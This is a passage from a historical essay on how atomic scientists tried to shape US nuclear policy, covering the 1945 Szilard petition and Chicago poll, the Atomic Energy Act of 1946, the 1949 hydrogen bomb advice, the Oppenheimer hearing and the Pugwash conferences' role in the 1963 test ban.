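Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he and his colleagues in Chicago "were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall", presumably because nobody wrote back.

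### The petition

With the report apparently lost, Szilard turned to a petition. In his draft of July 3, he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and wrote that American air raids on Japan already used methods the public had condemned when Germany bombed England. He asked Truman not to use the bomb "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the laboratory signed this draft, according to a note on Szilard in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, but he never submitted it. He rewrote it to win wider support.

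The final text, dated July 17, drops the passages about ruthlessness and about England. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) now asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan did refuse, he asked that the president make the decision himself, in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard also added a passage on rival powers and an American "obligation of restraint".

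Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the petition, although his letters that August gave the number as 67. The signers included Wigner, Bartky and the head of the biology division, along with many junior chemists, physicists and research assistants. Only two of the Franck Report's seven authors, Szilard and Nickson, signed it.

Szilard did not expect the petition to work. In a letter to colleagues at other sites, he predicted that the president would decide largely on grounds of expediency (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He said he had left such arguments out because a short petition could not do them justice. He still wanted a large number of scientists "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposed on moral grounds. He reminded his colleagues that many people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest, though Germans would have risked their lives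 by doing so.

At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, some scientists agreed with the substance of the petition but wanted different wording. The UC San Diego Library holds a July 13 version, apparently from Oak Ridge, that would have allowed the bomb's use only if Japan had been given a chance to surrender on terms that let it develop peacefully, Japan had received convincing warnings of a new weapon, and the allies shared responsibility for using it. Sixty-seven people at Oak Ridge signed another petition, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power before using it without restriction.

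Other colleagues thought Szilard was wrong. Teller, at Los Alamos, declined to sign the petition and, after Oppenheimer advised against it, did not circulate it. He wrote to Szilard that the best hope was to get the facts before the public, and that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. Compton had made a similar argument in his note on the Franck Report. In one counter-petition, colleagues asked whether the men at the front were not entitled to the weapons that scientists had made for them.

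### A poll that both sides could quote

Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out how many of the scientists there agreed with Szilard. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the patent division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) puts the turnout at 150 of about 250 people.

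| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
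| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the poll to Thursday, July 18, but July 18 was a Wednesday. The poll took place before the bomb test of July 16, so the right date is probably Thursday, July 12.

Compton told his superiors that he also preferred the favoured option. In his memoirs he added up the votes for the first three options and counted 87 per cent as willing to accept military use, at least if nothing else brought surrender. Szilard's side could instead add up the votes for the last four and say that 85 per cent did not want the Army simply to use the bomb in the most effective way.

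Both sums are correct. Almost half the votes went to the second option, a "military demonstration in Japan", which nobody had defined. A voter might have pictured an explosion over a naval base, or over a forest within sight of Tokyo. An Army officer could just as well have taken it to mean destroying one city and then asking for surrender, which is roughly what happened at Hiroshima. The wording slightly favoured the Army's reading, because the next option was a separate, "experimental" demonstration. But voters had little time to think, and few could have known what targets the Army had in mind. The poll shows that only 13 per cent chose to rule out using the bomb in combat, but not how many would have approved of bombing Hiroshima.

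### How far obstruction explains the result

Truman never saw the petition, as Burr confirms. Szilard sent it through official channels. On July 24, Compton passed it, together with the poll and the other petitions, to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, who forwarded the papers to Groves the next day. Groves held them until August 1, then sent them to Stimson's office. Officials there decided not to send them on to the White House because they considered the question settled and Truman was still abroad.

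Groves had no wish to help Szilard and had him under surveillance. On July 4, while Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves wrote to Cherwell seeking material to use against him (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Someone later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project, which suggests that officials considered punishing them. Secrecy laws also prevented Szilard from taking the petition to the public. Even after Japan surrendered, he had to telegraph the journal *Science* that he could not release the petition's text.

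Even if Groves had forwarded the petition immediately, it would have had little more time to influence the decision. The Army completed the order to bomb Japan on July 25, the day after Compton sent the petition on. To arrive before then, the petition would have had to reach Truman in Potsdam overnight, and it asked him to reverse a plan that his most trusted advisers supported.

The Franck Report met less obstruction. The aide's lie kept Franck from a conversation with Stimson that might have mattered, but the report's argument still reached Stimson's advisers in time for them to discuss it. Bard, an under secretary with a seat on the Interim Committee, had the access that Franck lacked. On June 27 he wrote a dissent proposing that the United States give Japan a preliminary warning, in keeping with its position as a "great humanitarian nation", but the plan did not change. The historian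 Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard also put the case to Truman in person, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

### A plan already in motion

By the time Franck reached Washington, the Target Committee had been discussing Japanese cities for six weeks and an air unit was preparing on the island of Tinian. Groves had told Truman in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Robert Norris, a biographer of Groves, concludes that Truman's decision "was a decision not to override previous plans". The historian Barton Bernstein similarly finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

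The surviving documents support Norris and Bernstein. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, draws on an interview from the early 1960s in which Groves scoffed at writers who imagined a formal written order from the president for the attack. Wellerstein warns that Groves is a self-serving witness, but no document has turned up in which Truman chose between bombing a city and demonstrating the bomb. By July 19, two days after the date on Szilard's petition, the first item of business for the Interim Committee (1945) was the future programme of atomic research.

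A plan with this much momentum was hard to stop, but an insider could change it. Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list over the objections of Groves, who wanted it to be the first target. He told Truman that destroying the city might embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Russians, a strategic argument much like those in the Franck Report. But Stimson was secretary of war, and he was asking to change a target, not to cancel the bombing.

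Bohr made his case early, so lateness does not explain why he failed. He met Churchill more than a year before Hiroshima and Roosevelt about eleven months before it, when nobody had yet chosen a target city, and both turned him down.

### The case officials had for rejecting the advice

Defenders of the decision can point out that the scientists never showed how their proposals would end the war. In June 1945 the battle for Okinawa was ending after terrible losses, and on June 18 Truman reviewed plans to land on the Japanese island of Kyushu on November 1. Historians still argue over how many casualties officials expected, and one Army planner at the time derided an estimate of 500,000. The defenders' argument doesn't depend on the highest figures, because any invasion would have killed a great many people on both sides, and so would more months of air raids and blockade.

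It was also unclear whether Japan would respond to a demonstration. In mid-July, American codebreakers read a message in which the Japanese foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender. A demonstration would also have used one of the few bombs available. Even after Hiroshima, Japan did not surrender at once. Emperor Hirohito first backed surrender at a conference that began on August 9, after the Soviet Union had entered the war and a second bomb had fallen on Nagasaki. Since the destruction of a city did not bring immediate surrender, a demonstration on an island would probably have had less effect. The scientists could reply that they had never promised a quick surrender, only a better chance of avoiding something worse later.

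The petition rested on a different idea, that Japan might accept clear terms. Some senior officials who knew Japan far better than the scientists did had already argued this. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo who was then acting secretary of state, told Truman on June 13 that failing to clarify the emperor's future would prolong the war and lead to many deaths. Stimson was sympathetic but Byrnes was not, and the final draft of the Potsdam Declaration left out the promise to keep the emperor.

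On July 26 the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out surrender terms and promised the Japanese a peaceful life. Japan's government did not accept it. In a narrow sense this met the first request of the Szilard petition, but Truman had never seen the petition, so the match is a good reason not to infer influence from results. He and his advisers had their own motives for the declaration, and the Army had completed its bombing order the day before. The terms also did not mention the emperor, the detail that mattered most in Tokyo. Truman wrote in his diary on July 25 that he was sure Japan would refuse.

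Divisions among the scientists made rejection easier. The panel could truthfully tell Stimson that opinion was not unanimous, and Haas observed that politics tends to decide when recognised experts disagree. The dissenters were mostly in one laboratory, and the four men with formal access disagreed with them. Even unanimity would probably not have stopped the bombing. If Oppenheimer and Fermi had asked for a demonstration, they might have forced a real discussion of it, but Stimson and Byrnes had their own reasons for using the bomb.

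Those reasons had a good deal to do with the Soviet Union, and the Franck committee's strategic argument may have hurt its own case. Stimson already understood that the bomb was dangerous. In April he had warned Truman that "modern civilization might be completely destroyed" and that the American monopoly could not last. But in May he also called the bomb a "master card" in diplomacy. As Sherwin observed, the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both assumed that an atomic attack would shock the Russians, but they drew opposite conclusions. The committee feared that the shock would destroy trust, while Byrnes hoped that it would make Moscow easier to deal with, so predicting a strong Soviet reaction was unlikely to dissuade him.

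The Franck Report failed mainly because officials assumed the bomb would be used and relied on their own judgement of the war and the Soviet Union. Obstruction kept the Szilard petition from reaching Truman, but it probably wasn't why the bombing went ahead.

However, in the same diary entry of July 25, Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", meaning "soldiers and sailors" and not women and children. Many historians have taken this as self-deception, but Wellerstein argues that Truman was mistaken about what the Army was going to bomb. Henry Wallace, who was at the cabinet meeting on August 10, after Nagasaki, wrote in his diary that Truman said he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, the fact most likely to have moved Truman in July was that the target was a city full of civilians.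 Szilard had written plainly of "the destruction of Japanese cities" in his draft of July 3, but he cut the phrase from the final version to get more signatures.

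## What did the atomic scientists win and lose after 1945?

Hiroshima revealed the bomb's existence, so scientists who had failed to reach Truman could take their case to Congress and the newspapers. They lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy and won a civilian commission. Oppenheimer then helped design an American plan for international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. In 1949 he chaired an official committee that advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. In 1954 a government lawyer used that advice against him at the hearing that ended his security clearance.

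### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The War Department started drafting an atomic energy law before the war ended. On October 3, 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass the resulting bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. It would have created a commission with a powerful administrator and deputy, and military officers could have held both posts in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May allowed only one day of hearings on the bill, at which Groves and Bush spoke in favor of it.

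Gosling writes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. All three had sat on the panel that saw no alternative to using the bomb on Japan. The opposition came mainly from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the two sites where scientists had petitioned in July. Scientists there objected to military control in peacetime and to penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. They also pointed out that a commission with such rules could hide its decisions from criticism.

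The scientists organised quickly. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi. Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon protested against the one-day hearing, and Szilard and others briefed a caucus of members of Congress. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Guilty Men*. In November the site groups formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), with a small Washington office and one secretary. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labour federation, supported the scientists.

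May gave way and held a second day of hearings on October 18, where Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, warned that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. The government had good reason to worry about this because it now needed people to staff the laboratories, whereas in July the scientists had already built the bomb and had nothing left to withhold.

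Senator Arthur Vandenberg meanwhile held up the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Truman's aide John Snyder sent the president a critique arguing that a good law should rest on scientific expertise, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a special committee on atomic energy. The committee spent weeks learning physics, with Condon as its adviser, and McMahon introduced a substitute bill on December 20.

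### A civilian commission with military secrecy

Groves attacked McMahon's bill, saying that its security was weak, that it gave the military too small a role and that it put weapons in civilian custody. The Senate passed an amended version in June 1946, and Truman signed it on August 1. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* met the scientists' main demand but went against them on secrecy.

| Issue | May-Johnson bill | Act of 1946 |
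|---|---|---|
| Control | Officers could fill the top two posts | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Potentially dominant | An officer runs the weapons division, and a military committee can appeal to the president through the service secretaries |
| Worst penalty for leaking secrets | Ten years in prison | Death, if a jury recommends it and the offender meant to harm the United States |

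McMahon's first draft had tried to leave basic science free and restrict only related technical information. As Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, legislators found the two hard to separate, and news of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 made them more anxious to keep secrets. The final Act restricted nearly all information about atomic weapons, bomb material and nuclear power. A discovery in these areas was "born classified", or secret as soon as someone made it, even outside the government. The Act also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see such information.

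The civilian commission counts as a binding rule that lasted, and the scientists have a strong claim to have caused it. Officials received their objections, Truman changed his position soon afterwards, and Snyder's critique largely matched theirs. Vandenberg's manoeuvre also mattered, but without the protests there would have been less reason to delay a bill that the president had endorsed and the Army wanted passed quickly. Civilian control of the weapons was less durable. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military gained custody of nearly the whole stockpile from Eisenhower's presidency onward.

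This is an awkward case for Haas's theory because the experts disagreed and the most senior ones lost. Oppenheimer also lost some standing among activists. One progressive group withdrew a speaking invitation because he had supported May-Johnson, according to *Notes for Chapter Ten* from Brotherhood of the Bomb.

### The plan for international control

Bohr's advice had led Churchill and Roosevelt to order enquiries into him in 1944, but by the end of 1945 the United States had publicly committed itself to seeking international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946, from Bohr's through the Bush-Conant memorandum to rival American and Soviet plans. In January 1946 Byrnes, now secretary of state, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. The committee relied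 on a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* took the American commitment as its starting point, so the consultants had to work out how international control could function rather than argue for it.

Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and supplied much of the central idea. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended, and the owners could change their minds. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous materials and run the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors who found a government secretly mining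 uranium or running its own separation plant would not need to prove that it wanted a bomb, because the activity itself would be a violation.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch added specific penalties for violations such as illegally possessing a bomb, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. According to Gosling, the consultants had deliberately avoided both subjects. The Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto and to have existing atomic weapons banned and destroyed before any system of control took effect. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect.

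Better advice would probably not have saved the plan. The consultants had already persuaded the administration to adopt most of their proposals, so they did not lack influence in Washington. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Truman as unwilling to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* points out that Stalin had his own bomb project. He had little reason to stop it while the Americans kept their weapons. Even the original version of the plan would have required him to let foreigners run Soviet mines and plants during a transition in which only the United States had bombs.

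Baruch's critics can fairly say that his demand on the veto gave Moscow an easy excuse. The consultants had left room for that demand by saying nothing about enforcement. But even with a softer text, the two governments would still have disagreed about who had to give something up first. The plan reached only "discussed" on the outcome scale because the vote bound nobody.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

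The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave scientists a permanent channel into government. It created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, appointed by the president, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on technical matters. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Fermi, Rabi, Conant and Seaborg. Lilienthal now headed the commission.

On October 5, 1949, a few weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, then known as the "Super", an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which would release far more energy than the atomic bomb alone. Strauss also asked the commission to consult the committee, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*.

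The General Advisory Committee met on October 29 and 30 without Seaborg, who was in Europe. Its report (1949) supported further weapons work, calling for studies of how to make more bomb material and for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. The members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. After that, its builders could make the explosion larger almost without limit by adding cheap deuterium. The members wrote that a weapon that could devastate hundreds of square miles could not be confined to military targets, and that smaller versions would offer no saving over ordinary atomic bombs.

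All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed a majority annex that called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and said that it "should never be produced". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, the American stockpile of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply, and that by holding back, the United States could set an example of limits on total war.

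Fermi and Rabi used even stronger moral language in their minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their request was easier for a president to accept, because they wanted him to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing methods would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors. If another country broke the pledge, the United States could reconsider.

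The commissioners split three to two. In Lilienthal's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb for the time being. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Smyth pointed out, as the committee had not, that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

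### Why an official committee lost

The committee had advantages the Franck group never had, including legal standing, access to secret information and near-unanimity. Haas's theory suggests it should have done well. But other scientists, most prominently Teller and Lawrence, were lobbying for the bomb. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, the most anyone could do was delay it by some years. Lilienthal warned Truman in a memorandum that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project", and that members of a congressional subcommittee had returned enthusiastic from Los Alamos and Berkeley, where Lawrence ran the laboratory.

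The scientists also lost their closest ally in Congress. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, which he called easily his longest letter to the president, McMahon argued against those who opposed a crash effort. He had agreed with the scientists about who should control atomic energy, but he did not share their view of weapons.

Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) gave the clearest version of the opposing case. He argued that if the United States alone renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union might be the only country to have it, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He corrected the commission's warning that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, citing newer studies that put the number at many hundreds. He also pointed out that the Scientific Panel of 1945, which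 included some members of the present committee, had recommended research on the same reactions.

Strauss thought that scientific advisers should judge whether the bomb would work and leave its military value to the Department of Defense. This was a strong point against the committee, because its technical findings did not settle whether to build the bomb. A better than even chance of success could be a reason to start. The case against building it depended on predictions about Soviet behaviour and about how much a larger bomb would add to deterrence. On those questions Truman could turn to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who said it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon.

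On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. He told Lilienthal to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible and left the scale and pace to the commission and the Department of Defense (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). He told the public that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). The order was narrower than the crash programme Strauss wanted, but in early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Between the two orders, Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

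The committee may still have given good advice. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that it had been basically correct. The design under discussion in 1949 did not work, and the programme succeeded only after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach in 1951. But the majority's doubt that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade looks weaker, because the Soviets tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955. York's verdict therefore depends on the committee's other claim, that the existing stockpile would have deterred an attack even if the Soviet Union had built the hydrogen bomb first.

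### The hearing of 1954

Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953, and that December it suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. As a colonel, he had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, but the letter also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

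Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* includes an exchange from the hearing in the spring of 1954, when the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, questioned Oppenheimer about the 1949 report. Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that the committee's opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb then quoted the majority annex's sentence that the bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Seaborg, the absent member, had written beforehand that he could not conclude the country should stay out of the work. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

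The commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer, with Smyth dissenting. Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, describes the official grounds as "fundamental defects" of character, including lies to security officers, and associations with Communists. The commission did not rest its decision on the hydrogen bomb. The defects and associations it cited were close to what the 1946 Act had told the FBI to investigate, so a law the scientists had helped to win contained the grounds for removing their most famous adviser.

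The 1949 advice probably mattered more to the decision to bring the case than to the official verdict. Officials had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations for years and had overlooked them. Wellerstein says the motive was political character assassination and the hearing was deliberately unfair, but thinks the commission would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own rules. Oppenheimer had lied, and the security standards of the time were strict.

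Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm conceded 68 years later that the commission had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations" (Department of Energy, *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, 2022). She vacated the decision but did not rule that Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance.

Historians often describe the hearing as a warning to other advisers. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argued in their biography of Oppenheimer that the hearing taught scientists to serve the government only as experts on narrow technical questions. There is some direct evidence of intimidation. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, the FBI looked for ways to prosecute Oppenheimer's defenders, including the physicist Jerrold Zacharias. Wellerstein reports that when a student tried to organise a protest at the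 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his professors told him to keep his head down.

It is harder to show that advisers became timid, because nobody can count those who read the hearing transcript and decided to say less. Oppenheimer had been cautious long before 1954, and The New York Review of Books notes that he protected his access to power by not contesting attacks on other scientists' political reliability. Rabi had signed the more strongly worded annex and defended Oppenheimer at the hearing, yet he kept his influence and later advised Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban.

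## Did the Pugwash conferences change arms control?

Rabi could advise Eisenhower on a test ban, but he had no easy way to learn what Soviet physicists were telling Nikita Khrushchev. The Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, provided a way when they began in 1957. Scientists at the conferences passed arguments, and at least one detailed proposal, between the two governments. Admirers also credit the conferences with a share in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the arms control of Mikhail Gorbachev's years in power, but the evidence for that is weaker. The conferences were one channel among several, and other groups arranged the best-known scientific agreement of the 1980s.

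### From the manifesto to the first conference

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll showered radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought scientists should next issue an authoritative statement of what nuclear war would mean. Britain already had an association of atomic scientists, but its vice-presidents with government ties had effectively vetoed antinuclear statements, according to Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash*.

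Russell therefore approached eminent individuals. Signing the statement was Einstein's last public act (Spaulding, 2025, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*), and Russell read it to reporters in London on July 9, 1955. Few of the eleven signers had worked on weapons. One exception was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany would not get a bomb.

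*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. This request was so general that it is hard to say what a government would have had to do to grant it. The manifesto supported an agreement to give up nuclear weapons, but "only as a first step", because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out. It did not ask for an end to nuclear tests, although *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) summarises it that way. It also made a more practical request, that scientists meet and assess the danger together.

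Russell, a firm anti-communist, spent two years arranging that meeting. He worked with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, and several colleagues in Britain, including Rotblat. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it and offered his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, as the venue. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Japan and China. Szilard attended, as did Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and now became the main American organiser.

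Eaton's friendship with Soviet leaders, who gave him the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, embarrassed the American group until it decided to stop taking his donations, according to the historian Paul Rubinson's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The group then asked about thirty foundations for money, and most refused. In June 1963 its chairman, the physicist Bernard Feld, wrote that it had "at present, practically no funds at hand."

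A small committee chose whom to invite. Participants circulated papers in advance, spoke as individuals, and agreed not to reveal outside the room who had said what. The organisers provided side rooms for private talks and added picnics and concerts to the programme, hoping that people would say things there that they could not say in a plenary session. Participants were then supposed to pass useful ideas quietly to officials at home. Diplomats now call this kind of unofficial contact "Track II".

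The Soviet side had better access to its government than the Western side did. As Kraft and Sachse explain, Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders who needed better-placed colleagues to reach their governments. Soviet members of the organising committee, such as Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, belonged to the scientific elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. The Soviet state chose its participants for political reliability, and officials briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. An American argument could therefore reach Soviet officials quite reliably, but a Soviet scientist who seemed to agree with it might have been following instructions.

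### The test ban of 1963

Nine of the first eleven conferences dealt with some aspect of a nuclear test ban. The main technical problem was detecting secret tests. Monitoring stations could detect most explosions in the air from far away, but an underground test looks much like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union saw these visits as a cover for spying.

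Several groups worked on the ban at once, and popular accounts sometimes give Pugwash credit for what others did.

| Route | Who took part | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | Scientists whom Eisenhower, and later Kennedy, consulted officially | Advice that a ban was compatible with American security |
| Geneva Conference of Experts, July–August 1958 | Official delegations from East and West | A joint design for a network of 160 to 170 land-based monitoring posts |
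| Linus Pauling's petition, January 1958 | Scientists writing to the United Nations | Publicity for the health risks of fallout |
| Public protest | Citizens and foreign governments alarmed by fallout | Pressure to stop testing in the open air |
| Pugwash conferences | Scientists attending privately | Informal soundings and a proposal for sealed seismic stations |

Some people used more than one of these routes. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the president's committee, went to the second Pugwash conference in the spring of 1958. He then told the committee and Eisenhower that a test ban would not endanger the country. After attending the Moscow conference in 1960, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work on a ban with the incoming president, John F. Kennedy. He then became Kennedy's science adviser.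 In a 1987 letter that Rubinson quotes, Wiesner called his Soviet contacts "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

Although that letter came 24 years after the treaty, Wiesner's reports at the time show that news from the conferences reached the White House. But when Rabinowitch promoted the meetings to George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, in March 1960, Kistiakowsky replied that he was "not at all sure" of their value. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, breaking an informal halt that had lasted almost three years. Conservative senators later accused the Soviet scientists in Moscow of lying to Wiesner while planning new tests. The scientists may not have known their government's plans, in which case they would have been a poor source of information about them.

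The best evidence for Pugwash's influence comes from the tenth conference, in London in September 1962. American and Soviet participants jointly proposed placing automatic seismic stations, sealed against tampering, on the territory of the nuclear powers. The host country would not need to admit permanent foreign staff, and outsiders could check the seals and read the records. More data from inside the Soviet Union would make it easier to tell earthquakes from explosions, so fewer events would need inspection.

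Khrushchev took up the idea within three months. On December 19 he wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. A head of government had put a proposal from a Pugwash conference into an official offer, which is close to what researchers who use process tracing call a "smoking gun". But the idea was not new, since an official American panel had suggested unmanned stations in 1959. Moscow also controlled who went to London, and it may have used the conference to try out an offer it was already considering.

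The offer failed. Kennedy's negotiators wanted eight to ten inspections a year and later came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 did not include the sealed stations, Pugwash's most specific contribution. It avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and checking for those did not require anyone to visit Soviet territory.

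The treaty's terms fit public fear of fallout much better. They banned the tests that spread the most radioactive material and allowed the rest, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. Pauling had probably done more than anyone else to connect testing with disease. The Nobel committee announced his Peace Prize on October 10, 1963, the day the treaty came into force. He attended four Pugwash conferences, but the organisers came to regard him as troublesome because they preferred to avoid publicity.

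The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev another reason to reach an agreement. They also had other private channels. The magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between them from that month until August 1963, as Kraft and Sachse note. The treaty is at the top of the outcome scale because it is still in force. Pugwash probably made it a little easier to negotiate, but it would be difficult to argue that the two leaders would not have signed it without the conferences.

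Some peace campaigners doubt that the treaty was much of a victory. One critic in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* argues that arms control made nuclear weapons "more acceptable because they could be controlled a bit". Testing did continue underground with much less public opposition, which supports this complaint. A defender of the treaty could answer that ending most fallout was worthwhile even if the arms race went on.

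### What governments wanted from the meetings

American participants' access to the White House peaked around the time of the test ban and then declined. In 1961, Senator Thomas Dodd's subcommittee published a report that portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes. Kennedy sent greetings to the conferences anyway. Lyndon Johnson sent one message, in early 1964, but later that year his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused a request for another, saying that Pugwash could survive without the "banality" of repeated official blessings. A State Department official had warned Bundy that a message might harm Johnson in an election year.

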